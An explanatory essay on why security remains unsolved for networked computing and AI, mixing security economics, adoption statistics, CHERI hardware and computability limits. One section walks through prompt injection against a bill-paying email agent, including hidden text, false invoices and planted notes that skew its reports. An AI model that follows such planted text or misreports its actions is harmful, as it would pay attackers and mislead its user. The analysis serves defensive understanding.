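# Why security remains unsolved for networked computing and AI

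## The argument and the terms it rests on

A computer system is secure if it keeps working as intended when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. The problem of security is about as old as shared computers, and the internet spread it. In November 1988 a self-copying program by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, disabled several thousand of the roughly 60,000 machines then online. An industry has since grown up around firewalls, virus scanners and software updates, and states have founded agencies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but attackers still get in. AI has added software that reads ordinary language and, increasingly, acts on what it reads.

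### The argument in four steps

The case that security remains unsolved runs as follows.

1. People and organisations rely more each year on networked computers and on AI.
2. Protection improves too, but more slowly than reliance grows.
3. The firms that could close the gap do not bear the full cost when their products fail.
4. Users must therefore either use these systems less or trust systems whose integrity they cannot check.

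Integrity here means the assurance that nobody has altered or steered the data, the software or the AI system without authorization.

Of these steps, the growing gap between reliance and protection is the hardest to establish, because there is no agreed way to measure protection. Richard Horne (2024), the NCSC's chief executive, described a "clearly widening gap" between the threat and the country's exposure to it on one side and its defences on the other. Joseph Jarnecki (2025), commenting for the defence think tank RUSI, cited a 50% rise within a year in the incidents that the NCSC classes as highly significant, and concluded that threats were intensifying faster than defences were hardening. However, the NCSC has some reason to stress the gap because its job is to warn, and the number of serious incidents can rise simply because there is more to attack.

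The step about costs comes from economics. A software firm's customers, and their customers in turn, bear much of the damage from a breach. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. The final step leaves out some intermediate options. For example, a company can let an AI system draft letters but keep it away from the payroll. Much of the dispute is over whether such limits are enough and whether people will keep to them once wider use saves time.

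### What "solved" could mean

In the strictest sense, security is solved when no attack succeeds, which nobody in the field expects. Asked when a company will be done investing in cyber security, Horne said "never", according to The Record, a cyber security news site. Horne added that the only benchmark that matters is how a company compares with its opponent. If that is right, an adequate defence can become inadequate as attackers improve, even if the defence itself stays the same.

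On a more forgiving reading, security counts as solved if losses stay tolerable. Burglary has never stopped, yet few people call door locks an unsolved problem. Sceptics of the argument have their strongest case here, since most people bank and shop online for years without serious loss. The British figures can be used to support either side. Among UK businesses that suffered a breach, the share reporting lost revenue or share value rose from 2% to 5%, according to a business advice service's summary of the government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*. The share more than doubled, but about 95% of the breached businesses reported no such loss. Whether losses are tolerable also depends on who bears them and on whether rare catastrophes count along with the usual small losses.

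The third possible meaning is a guarantee that someone can check, such as a proof that a program cannot leak a key or an inspection showing that nobody has tampered with a model. Engineers can give such guarantees for some components, under stated assumptions. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that vulnerabilities will always remain, and cites Kurt Gödel's proof that mathematical systems are incomplete or inconsistent. This is an analogy, since Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems that can express arithmetic and does not imply that any particular program has a vulnerability.

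So whether security is solved depends on what "solved" means. A person can consistently say that card payment security is solved, in the sense that losses are tolerable, and that security for an AI system with access to the same bank account is not solved in any of the senses above.

### Why a reliable system may still be insecure

All software contains mistakes. Schneier estimates that a modern application has hundreds if not thousands, most so obscure that ordinary use never triggers them. A mistake becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can use it to make the system do what its owner does not want. Schneier illustrates the difference with tax law. A typing error in the US tax act of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise bills of $10,000 or more. The error was a bug but not a vulnerability, because no one could exploit it to pay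 less tax. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" was a vulnerability, because it let technology companies move profits to tax havens through subsidiaries in two countries.

Reliability concerns how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an adversary deliberately searches for rare failures. Suppose an email assistant mishandles one message in 100,000. A user who receives 50 messages a day would see a failure about once every five and a half years, and would reasonably call the product reliable. But an attacker can generate messages automatically and try them on a private copy of the assistant. If each message has an independent chance *p* of causing the failure, the chance of finding at least one that works in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 100,000 and a million tries, the chance is more than 99.99%. The attacker can then send the message that worked to every user of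 the assistant. Real attackers often need fewer tries, because they learn from near misses.

The usual remedy is a patch, a software update that removes a known vulnerability. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an online essay on AI safety, warns against relaxing after fixing one flaw, since that makes sense only if no capable opponent is looking for similar flaws. The essay gives the example of a prison where guards start watching the prisoners who work in office block 17. The work there improves, but prisoners dig their escape tunnel from block 18 instead, so the prison is no safer.

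The essay responds to a view it quotes from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that understanding how parts work and assembling them deliberately produces systems that do what people want. Shah's view has considerable merit for ordinary software, because careful engineering removes vulnerabilities along with other bugs. Human attackers also have limited budgets, and each hole a defender closes makes the next one more expensive to find, but the adversary in the essay is a future AI far more capable than its makers.

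### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see something, as when a pharmacy keeps a customer's prescriptions from the customer's employer. Integrity, in the sense given above, holds when the account number on a builder's invoice is still the one the builder typed. Availability means that a system works when people need it, as when a supermarket's card terminal accepts payment on a Saturday morning.

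Confidentiality, integrity and availability can conflict. A hospital that demands a fresh password for every record protects confidentiality but makes the records less available, and in an emergency the delay may be the greater harm. Integrity is the hardest of the three for a user to judge from outside because an altered account number, unlike a dead terminal, shows no visible sign that anything is wrong.

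### Language models, agents and the points of attack

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer requests. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and accounts so that it can act as well as answer. Agents brought with them an attack called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an AI system reads, and the system follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Prompt injection is hard to fix because the model receives the user's request and the planted text in one stream, with no reliable barrier between them.

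Consider a user who asks a personal agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this week.

| Step | What happens | How an outsider could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Email in | The mail service files a message in the inbox. | Anyone who knows the address can write to it, under a forged name or from the plumber's own hijacked account. |
| Search | The agent looks for messages about a plumber and an invoice. | A sender can word a false invoice so that the search finds it first. |
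| Model reads | The language model receives the request and the email together. | Text in the email, perhaps white on a white background, can redirect the model. This is prompt injection. |
| Model decides | The model writes a command for the payment tool, with a name, a sum and an account number. | Someone who has tampered with the model's training data, or with the tool's written description, can bias the command. |
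| Tool acts | The bank carries out the command, because the agent has logged in as the user. | Someone who has altered the payment software or stolen its login key can change the command or add another. |
| Report back | The agent writes that it has paid, and may save a note for next time. | The planted text can also shape the report, or leave a false note that steers later requests. |

Together, these points form the agent's attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker could try to get into or influence the system. Several of them require no break-in; the sender of the false invoice, for example, needs only an email address.

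The attacker's gain depends separately on authority exposure, which is the data, systems and decisions that the agent is allowed to reach. If the agent can only draft replies, the attacker gets a bad draft that the user may catch, but if it has access to the bank account, the attacker can take money. Approving each payment helps if the user knows the plumber's real account number and checks it every time.

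People are open to interference too. Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices by means the person does not notice or would reject if they did. A labelled advertisement is ordinary persuasion, but a chatbot manipulates its user if it steers them towards a pension fund without disclosing that the fund's seller pays for this. The distinction is hard to apply because nobody can directly observe what a person would have rejected. Manipulation is also an old way to break into computers. The Belfer Center essay describes tricking someone into giving up a password as an attack on trust and authority more than on any machine. Agents combine the two problems because whoever steers the model can use it to steer the person who relies on it.

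### How much people rely on these systems

In the European Union, 93% of people used the internet at least once a week in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). The number of people online there can hardly grow much, but they can still entrust more to networked systems. Official statistics on AI give some idea of how fast this is growing.

Germany's federal statistics office, Destatis, reports in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that 37% of firms in Germany with ten or more employees use AI in 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure is 73%. Wagner (2026), in *Gut vier von zehn Menschen in Deutschland nutzen generative KI*, reported for Reuters that 42% of Germans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2026, up from 32% in 2025. Only 5% said they stayed away because of security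 concerns, while 42% saw no need for it.

American levels look lower, partly because the question differs. The Census Bureau asks businesses of all sizes whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table a consultancy compiled for Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Small changes in method shift these figures substantially. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that about 12% of the largest firms answered yes in September 2025, when the bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 30% by February 2026, after it began asking about any business function. Weighting by employment also raises the figure. In a Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those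 firms accounted for 32% of employment.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the official British survey behind the loss figures above, provides the nearest thing to a direct comparison of reliance and protection for AI. In fieldwork from August to December 2025, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures in place to manage the risks. The comparison is rough because a firm that is only considering AI has little to protect yet. The survey also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether the gap is widening.

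None of these surveys measures dependence, meaning what stops when a system stops, but the outage of 19 July 2024 showed it. That morning CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Falcon, a product that organisations install to detect intruders. Falcon runs in the innermost layer of the Windows operating system, so the error crashed the whole machine, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Microsoft put the number of crashed devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

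In the terms above, this was a failure of reliability that took away availability. It involved no attacker and came from a product bought for security. An intruder who controlled the same update channel could have reached the same machines. Most customers are poorly placed to notice such a dependence in advance. According to the trade association techUK's summary of the British survey, only one in ten businesses reviews the risks from its immediate suppliers. A count of firms that use AI also doesn't show how many of them rent the same model from the same company.

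### What the different kinds of evidence can contribute

Governments have to decide before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Economic theory can explain why sensible firms would keep underinvesting in security, given certain assumptions about who pays and who knows what, but it cannot measure the shortfall. Changes in law come closer to testing the explanation. If a legislature makes sellers pay for insecure products and the products then improve, that supports the claim that sellers underinvest because others bear the costs, though other things will have changed in the same years and could also explain the improvement.

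Proofs in computer science hold for every possible attacker within a stated model, but a real system may not fit that model. Laboratory tests on actual AI systems can measure how often a given attack succeeds, though the result applies only to the version tested and doesn't show much about how often criminals try the attack. Incidents show how attacks work in practice, often in great detail, but they are chosen for being dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

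Measuring how often attacks happen requires records and surveys. Both miss attacks that the victim never noticed, and a rise in reported attacks may reflect better detection or a new duty to report. The problem is worse for manipulation, because a person who has not noticed the influence has nothing to report. Controlled experiments can avoid this problem by exposing a randomly chosen group to an influence and comparing their later beliefs or choices with those of an unexposed group. These experiments tend to be short and have low stakes, so it is unclear how far their results apply to an assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

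## Economic theory: why markets supply too little security

The modern economics of security dates largely from 2001, when the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. Many engineers then expected better access controls, cryptographic proofs and intrusion detectors to solve the problem. Anderson had noticed that cash-machine fraud was worse in countries where banks could make customers prove the bank wrong. He concluded that security is likely to fail wherever those who could protect a system don't suffer when protection fails.

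Firms and customers can end up with less security than they would jointly have been willing to pay for, even if none of them is greedy and all of them act sensibly given what they know and what they stand to lose.

### The reward for shipping first

A word processor is worth more to its user if colleagues use the same one. The first copy is expensive to develop, later copies cost almost nothing, and switching to a rival product means converting files and retraining staff. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its customers to a rival that ships sooner. Anderson describes the resulting policy as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational in many such markets.

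The maker of an operating system also has to attract other firms to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses in the 1990s, had access controls, but they often made no difference because most applications ran with an administrator's privileges. Microsoft had won over developers, but its users were less secure as a result.

Anderson and Moore argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that once a vendor has captured its market, it tends to add security, often more than customers want, because tight controls make it harder for them to leave. Anderson had heard of laser printers that checked whether a toner cartridge was genuine and quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300 if it came from a competitor. Manufacturers could evidently build working protection when it protected their own revenue.

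The race for market share explains poor security in young products better than in old ones. A dominant vendor no longer has to hurry and can go back to do the security work it skipped. If it doesn't, something else must make that work unprofitable.

### A market for lemons

One such reason is that buyers cannot tell how secure a product is. Economists call information asymmetric when the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. The standard example is George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, which Anderson retells with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the "lemons", worth $1,000 each. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

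Software buyers are in a similar position. If two firms say their products are secure but only one has spent money on security, customers who cannot tell which one will not pay extra, and the careful firm must absorb the expense or stop spending. Anderson and Moore point out that the vendor often does not know how secure its own software is, and buyers will not pay extra for security that neither side can measure. The person choosing the product may also have personal reasons not to examine its security closely. Anderson observes that managers buy products they know are second-rate from big-name suppliers to lower their risk of being fired when something goes wrong.

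Independent certification, an obvious remedy, has an incentive problem of its own. Under the Orange Book, an older American standard, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Later European rules, and then the international Common Criteria, had vendors pay for the evaluation, which gave them a motive to look for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach satisfactory in none, though disputed cases are hardly a fair sample. Anderson and Moore report better evidence from Benjamin Edelman, who found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those carrying one large company's seal of approval. Dubious sites were keener to buy a seal because they had the most to gain from it.

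Good products survive in real software markets, although the lemons model, taken literally, predicts that they vanish. Some companies have built a reputation for security, and a customer who renews a contract every year can punish a supplier for security failures. But reputation works only if customers learn about failures and can trace them to the product, which is easier with a crash than with a data theft that nobody notices for a year.

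### Who pays when a product fails

Even if buyers could judge security perfectly, vendors would have a reason to skimp on it if somebody else paid for the damage, and contracts often make others pay. According to RUSI's *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, terms of use leave buyers, users and ultimately wider society bearing the risk, and vendors rarely have an incentive to invest in security. Anderson gives the example of digital signature laws, which move the risk of forgery from the bank that builds and relies on the signature system to the person who supposedly signed.

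A model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002 makes it possible to work out how much this matters. A firm chooses how much to spend on security, and each further pound lowers the probability of a breach by less than the one before. For illustration, let a breach cost £1 million, and let its probability after spending *z* pounds be

0.64 / (1 + *z*/£10,000).

With no spending the risk is 64%. The first £10,000 halves it to 32%, but halving it again takes another £20,000.

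The firm should keep spending as long as an extra pound cuts its own expected loss by more than a pound. If it bears the whole loss, an extra pound saves it £64/(1 + *z*/£10,000)². This saving falls to £1 when the bracket equals 8, so the firm spends £70,000 and is left with a risk of 8%. If it bears only a quarter of the loss, the 64 becomes 16 and the saving falls to £1 when the bracket equals 4, so the firm stops at £30,000 with a risk of 16%.

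| Share of the loss the firm bears | Spending | Remaining risk | Firm's total cost | Expected loss to others | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | £70,000 | 8% | £150,000 | £0 | £150,000 |
| One quarter | £30,000 | 16% | £70,000 | £120,000 | £190,000 |
| One sixteenth | £10,000 | 32% | £30,000 | £300,000 | £330,000 |

The firm that bears a quarter of the loss acts in its own financial interest by stopping early. If it spent £70,000 on security, its total cost would be £90,000 instead of £70,000. Stopping early saves it £20,000 but costs everyone else £60,000, so the social cost rises by £40,000. A firm that bore less than one sixty-fourth of the loss would spend nothing.

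In the table, the social optimum, which is the best outcome for society as a whole, still carries an 8% risk of a breach. Halving that risk to 4% would cost another £80,000 and reduce expected losses by only £40,000. A breach therefore does not prove that a firm spent too little, and demanding perfect security can waste money, as neglect can. The private optimum, which is the best choice for the firm alone, differs from the social optimum only because part of the loss falls on others.

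Real firms don't know this curve. The figures here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the model leaves out attackers who adapt to defences. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, because as long as extra spending reduces risk, a firm that bears less of the loss has less reason to spend.

Insurance could in principle correct some of this, since charging careless firms more would give them a reason to improve. Anderson and Moore found the market for such policies underdeveloped when they wrote, partly because one flaw in a widely used system can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 caused this kind of loss.

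### When one firm's safety depends on another's

In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machine but would hardly spend $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. This is an externality, because the harm falls on the websites and the owner of the hijacked machine may not even notice.

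Varian also modelled what happens when several people contribute to the safety of one system. The result, which Anderson and Moore summarise, depends on how their efforts combine. Testing depends on total effort, since only one person needs to find each bug. The person who gains most from a reliable system relative to the cost of effort then does the work, and the others free-ride. Writing code more often depends on the weakest link, because one careless programmer can make the whole system vulnerable. The outcome then depends on whoever has the least reason to take care. Adding people makes a system more reliable when total effort matters and less reliable when the weakest link does, so software companies should hire more testers but fewer, better programmers.

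In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) asked when a firm will protect itself if a neighbour's carelessness can still harm it. Their main example was airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from another carrier, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 in 1988. The same reasoning applies to two companies with linked computer networks.

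Consider an example with two firms, in which a successful attack costs a firm 100. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of being attacked directly. Protection costs 17 and removes that risk, but if the other firm is unprotected, there is still a 0.3 chance that an attack will spread from its network. A firm can lose the 100 only once. The expected costs are as follows.

| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not protect |
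|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects | A: 17, B: 17 | A: 47, B: 20 |
| Firm A does not protect | A: 20, B: 47 | A: 44, B: 44 |

The 47 is the price of protection plus an expected loss of 30 from the neighbour. The 44 is an expected loss of 20 from a direct attack, plus 30 multiplied by the 0.8 chance that a direct attack has not already done the damage.

If B protects, A does better to protect too, at a cost of 17 instead of 20. If B doesn't, A does better to stay unprotected, at a cost of 44 instead of 47. B faces the same choice. Both protecting and neither protecting are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The firms pay a total of 34 if both protect and 88 if neither does, and they can get stuck in the more expensive outcome even though both know all the figures in the table.

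This happens because a neighbour's weakness lowers the value of a firm's own protection. If A's neighbour is safe, protection saves A an expected loss of 20. If the neighbour is unsafe, protection saves only 14, because three times in ten the loss would have happened anyway. When protection costs between 14 and 20, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both firms buy it and one in which neither does. Below 14, each firm buys it regardless of what the other does, and above 20 neither does.

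This situation is more hopeful than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting even when the other cooperates. Here a subsidy of slightly more than 3 would persuade one firm to protect itself, the other would follow without a subsidy, and the subsidy could then stop. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, call this tipping. They conclude that persuading a few key players may substitute for working with the whole population.

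It is harder to get a larger group to adopt protection, especially in computing. A bomb destroys only one aircraft, however many airlines exchange bags, but a computer virus copies itself, so every unprotected machine on a network is a separate threat to all the others. If each unprotected neighbour has the same 0.3 probability of infecting a firm, independently of the rest, protection is worth 14 to a firm with one such neighbour but only about 0.6 to a firm with ten, and the incentive to protect approaches zero as the network grows.

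In the basic model, everyone knows the risks and attackers do not choose their victims. If attackers instead look for the easiest target, a firm whose neighbours have protected themselves becomes the obvious next victim and has more reason to invest. Interdependence therefore does not always lead to underinvestment. Some protection only diverts attackers to others, as a visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door, and firms can spend more on this kind of protection than is good for everyone.

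### The British critique of the market, and CHERI as a test

The NCSC has adopted much of this reasoning. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told a conference that companies know how to build secure technology but that the market gives them no incentive to do so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* (2024). Whitehouse and a colleague repeated the criticism in an official blog post in June 2025, writing that customers, insurers, the government and wider society, rather than vendors, end up paying for underinvestment, as quoted in The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall*.

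Vendors reply that customers do not ask for secure products, and government research supports this. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) describes consumers who have not been demanding more secure technology because they are largely unaware of the risks. But this lack of demand is weak evidence of what customers would value if they could judge security. In a market for lemons, buyers do not pay more for a good car because they cannot tell which cars are good.

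A British-backed hardware technology called CHERI offers something close to a test, because it addresses an economic disadvantage for defenders that Anderson identified in 2001. Anderson imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug, while a defender who tests for 10 million hours finds thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson put the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug at 10%, but his stated rates imply 1%, which strengthens his point. One way out he considered was a single fix that removes a large class of bugs at once.

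CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, is meant to be such a fix. Programs written in the widely used languages C and C++ keep track of data by its address in memory. If a mistake lets a program read or write outside the area it should be using, an attacker can often exploit it to steal data or take control. A CHERI processor stores the limits of that area alongside each address and blocks any access outside them. Memory errors of this general kind account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities that vendors patch and publicly catalogue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CHERI Security Hardware Program Essential to UK Security, Says Government*. Developers can keep most of their existing code, but they have to recompile it and adapt parts of it.

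Work on CHERI began around 2010, according to RISC-V International's *Memory safety will be key to tackle fundamental cyber security* (2025). In 2018, the British research funding agency asked industry what challenges it could help with. According to Goodacre (2024), who directed the programme that followed, companies described a failure in market dynamics that kept them from introducing technology to block such attacks. The government put £80 million into the programme, and industry put in £200 million. Arm, the British company whose designs are in almost every mobile phone, built a working prototype.

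Sixteen years after work on CHERI began, hardly anyone can buy a product that contains it. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) finds adoption still concentrated in evaluations, prototypes and early pilots, and lists limited commercial demand among the main barriers. The alliance exists to promote CHERI, so it has little reason to understate progress. The first chips with a version of CHERI for small devices arrived in March 2026. A co-founder of the firm that makes them announced them in CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026).

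The incentive theory predicts slow uptake, but other explanations fit as well. Much of the delay looks like a deadlock between industries. According to the DSIT research, chip makers will not build hardware that has no software, and developers will not write software for hardware that does not exist. Such a deadlock could arise even if every firm bore the full cost of its own breaches. Anderson and Moore describe the same obstacle for secure internet protocols, and note that the ones that spread, such as SSH (used to log in to remote machines), were useful to a single organisation before anyone else had adopted them.

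Another possible explanation is that the technology is immature. In *CHERI*, a talk to its supporters, Whitehouse (2026) listed barriers that included component costs, poor availability and the quality of the programming tools, as well as incentives. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), which reports a year-long evaluation in defence, observes that suppliers want evidence from several realistic long-term studies before they invest. Such caution is reasonable with any new processor design.

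Comparing industries could distinguish these explanations better than looking at the overall delay. The DSIT research rates adoption in mobile phones as unlikely in the near term, because CHERI would have to compete for chip space with features that customers do ask for, and an enormous stock of software would need updating. The research predicts that embedded devices, such as industrial controllers, will come first, because their processors are simpler and a maker that supports a product for many years would itself spend less on patches. The first chips are indeed for small devices. This fits the idea that security sells where the buyer or maker keeps the benefit, but embedded devices are also technically the easiest place to start, so it is not yet clear how much of this pattern is due to incentives and how much to engineering.

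### When ignoring security is rational

Customers who don't ask for security may be acting rationally rather than out of ignorance. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that this is often true of people who ignore security advice. Following the advice can prevent direct losses from an attack, but it takes time and effort every day, whether or not anyone ever attacks them. Herley calculated that if users spent even one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from such fraud. Warnings about website certificates were even less worth heeding, since practically every one that users saw was a false alarm.

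The argument reverses the externality. Experts who write security advice bear none of the burden on the millions of people who spend hours following it, so they have no reason to limit how much they ask. On this view, some "underinvestment" by users is a sensible refusal to follow advice that isn't worth the time it takes.

Whether ignoring security advice is also good for society depends on the harm to others. Suppose a precaution takes one minute a day, or about six hours a year, which costs £91 for someone who values an hour at £15. If it prevents a 1% annual chance of losing £500, the expected saving is £5, and the user is right not to bother. If the attacker would also use the hijacked account to cheat the user's friends out of £2,000, the expected saving to everyone rises to £25, which is still less than £91. But if the account instead opens a way into an employer's network, where the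 damage averages £20,000, the expected saving is £205. Ignoring the advice is then still rational for the user, but it costs society more than it saves.

So Herley's point does not refute Anderson's. It applies most strongly to advice that takes a lot of attention and prevents little harm, and it supports protection that requires nothing from the user, such as a processor that blocks memory errors by itself. A user who sensibly ignores a warning might still have been better off if the manufacturer had made the warning unnecessary.

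### Safety investment in the AI supply chain

Most companies that use AI rent a model from a provider and put it into their own product, so responsibility is split between the two. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot says something toxic or gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined.

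The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm may then add training with its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, β measures how quickly training reduces them, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The formula is mathematically identical to one Gordon and Loeb used for breaches.

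The provider tends to invest too little in safety because it pays for all of its training but recovers only part of the value through fees, since the firms keep a share of the gain when they bargain. Tsoy's formulas allow a rough illustration. Suppose the provider charges a subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the provider's data helps the firms in proportion to the square root of its amount. The provider then uses only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's joint profits, as long as the firms still add training of their own. All the firms would gain if they jointly paid for more, but separate negotiations do not lead to this.

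The firms themselves, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each hopes to win sales from its rivals. Tsoy reaches this result by assuming that accidents raise a firm's own costs. In Anderson's account of the software market, vendors pass the damage on to others, and competition leads them to neglect security. If chatbot operators could disclaim responsibility as easily as software vendors do, they would have much less reason to compete on safety.

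In this model, a regulator that enforces a minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, but a very strict standard cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Fines have a similar drawback, and subsidies need public money. These conclusions assume identical firms, perfect enforcement, and an AI model that helps its users without letting any of them dominate the others. The main measure of welfare also omits the harm accidents do to consumers, so investment that looks excessive to the industry may not be excessive for consumers.

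The bigger limitation here is that Tsoy models accidents, not attacks, and excludes catastrophic risks. More training data makes ordinary errors rarer in a fairly predictable way, but attackers search for the errors that remain, so the same spending could reduce the risk from deliberate attack much less.

### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from a different scarcity, the human capacity to check work. They argue that AI agents make tasks ever cheaper to carry out, while people's capacity to check the results grows much more slowly. In their model, the cost of checking equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time a mistake takes to appear, divided by the checker's experience. A mistake in a few lines of text appears within seconds, but a flaw in a large program or an investment strategy may stay hidden for years.

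A firm uses an agent whenever the agent is cheaper than a worker, and checks the output only if checking fits its budget. It may therefore rationally automate tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Suppose checking one piece of an agent's work costs £50, the work has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw does £10,000 of damage, of which £2,000 falls on the firm. Checking would save the firm £20 on average and society as a whole £100. The firm skips the check because it costs more than the firm would save, even though it costs less than society would save. This is the Gordon–Loeb result applied to verification instead of security spending.

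Catalini and colleagues call the accumulated damage a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the faulty output looks like good output until it fails. They calculate it by multiplying the amount of agent work by the share that nobody can reliably check and by how far the agents deviate from what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, 40% of it unchecked and a deviation of 10%, the result is 40 units of hidden bad work. If firms double their use of agents and the unchecked share rises to 60%, the result is 120 units, even if the deviation stays at 10%.

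They also expect the unchecked share to rise by itself. People learn to check work by doing it, so firms that automate junior jobs stop training the future senior staff who would supervise the machines. Using one AI system to check another lowers the apparent cost, but in the model the checker shares the blind spots of the system it checks, so confidence rises faster than quality.

Much of the alarming conclusion follows from these assumptions, which the paper supports more with examples than with measurements. Its simplified model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It also assumes that errors in AI checking are strongly correlated with errors in the work, but a firm might weaken that correlation by using a differently built system or a conventional program as the checker. The paper acknowledges that better monitoring tools, training in simulations and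 stricter liability (the legal duty to pay for harm) could contain the problem.

The mechanism itself requires only that some work be easier to produce than to check and that part of the damage fall on outsiders. How much work fits that description will vary by task. A computer can check a formal proof in seconds, but nobody can fully check advice on a thirty-year pension until the pension is due.

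## What computer science says can and cannot be guaranteed

Computers can check particular programs when people have too little time to do so, but logicians showed in the mid-twentieth century that this cannot work for every program. AI has recently made such checking much easier, but only part of that progress carries over to language models.

### No procedure can judge every program

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to whether a program ever sends the customer list to a stranger, because that is a property of its behaviour. It does not apply to whether a program contains the word *send*, which a computer can check by searching the program's text.

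The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the procedure cannot exist.

A perfect safety checker is impossible, because it could be used to determine whether any given program stops, which no procedure can always do. For any program P, one can write a new program that first runs P, sealed off from the network, and then emails the customer list to a stranger. If P stops, the new program leaks the list. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches that step. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. An AI model cannot get around this limit, because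 a model running on a computer is itself a procedure.

The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right. A programmer can still write one program carefully and prove it safe. It is also possible to build a checker that may answer "don't know", and most practical tools work this way. They reject every program they cannot show to be safe, including some that are safe. How much this hinders programmers depends on how easily they can rewrite a rejected program in a form the tool accepts.

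### Languages that rule out a class of mistakes

Memory-safe programming languages apply this idea on a large scale. They are designed to prevent the memory errors that CHERI processors block in hardware. The compiler for Rust, a newer alternative to C and C++, rejects any program that breaks strict rules about which parts of it may use a piece of data and when. When the compiler cannot check something in advance, it adds a check that runs with the program.

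Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, provides the best-known measurements. By Google's count, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other vulnerabilities became more common. Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Writing new code in safer languages helped a great deal, because memory vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, while people gradually find and fix the ones in older code.

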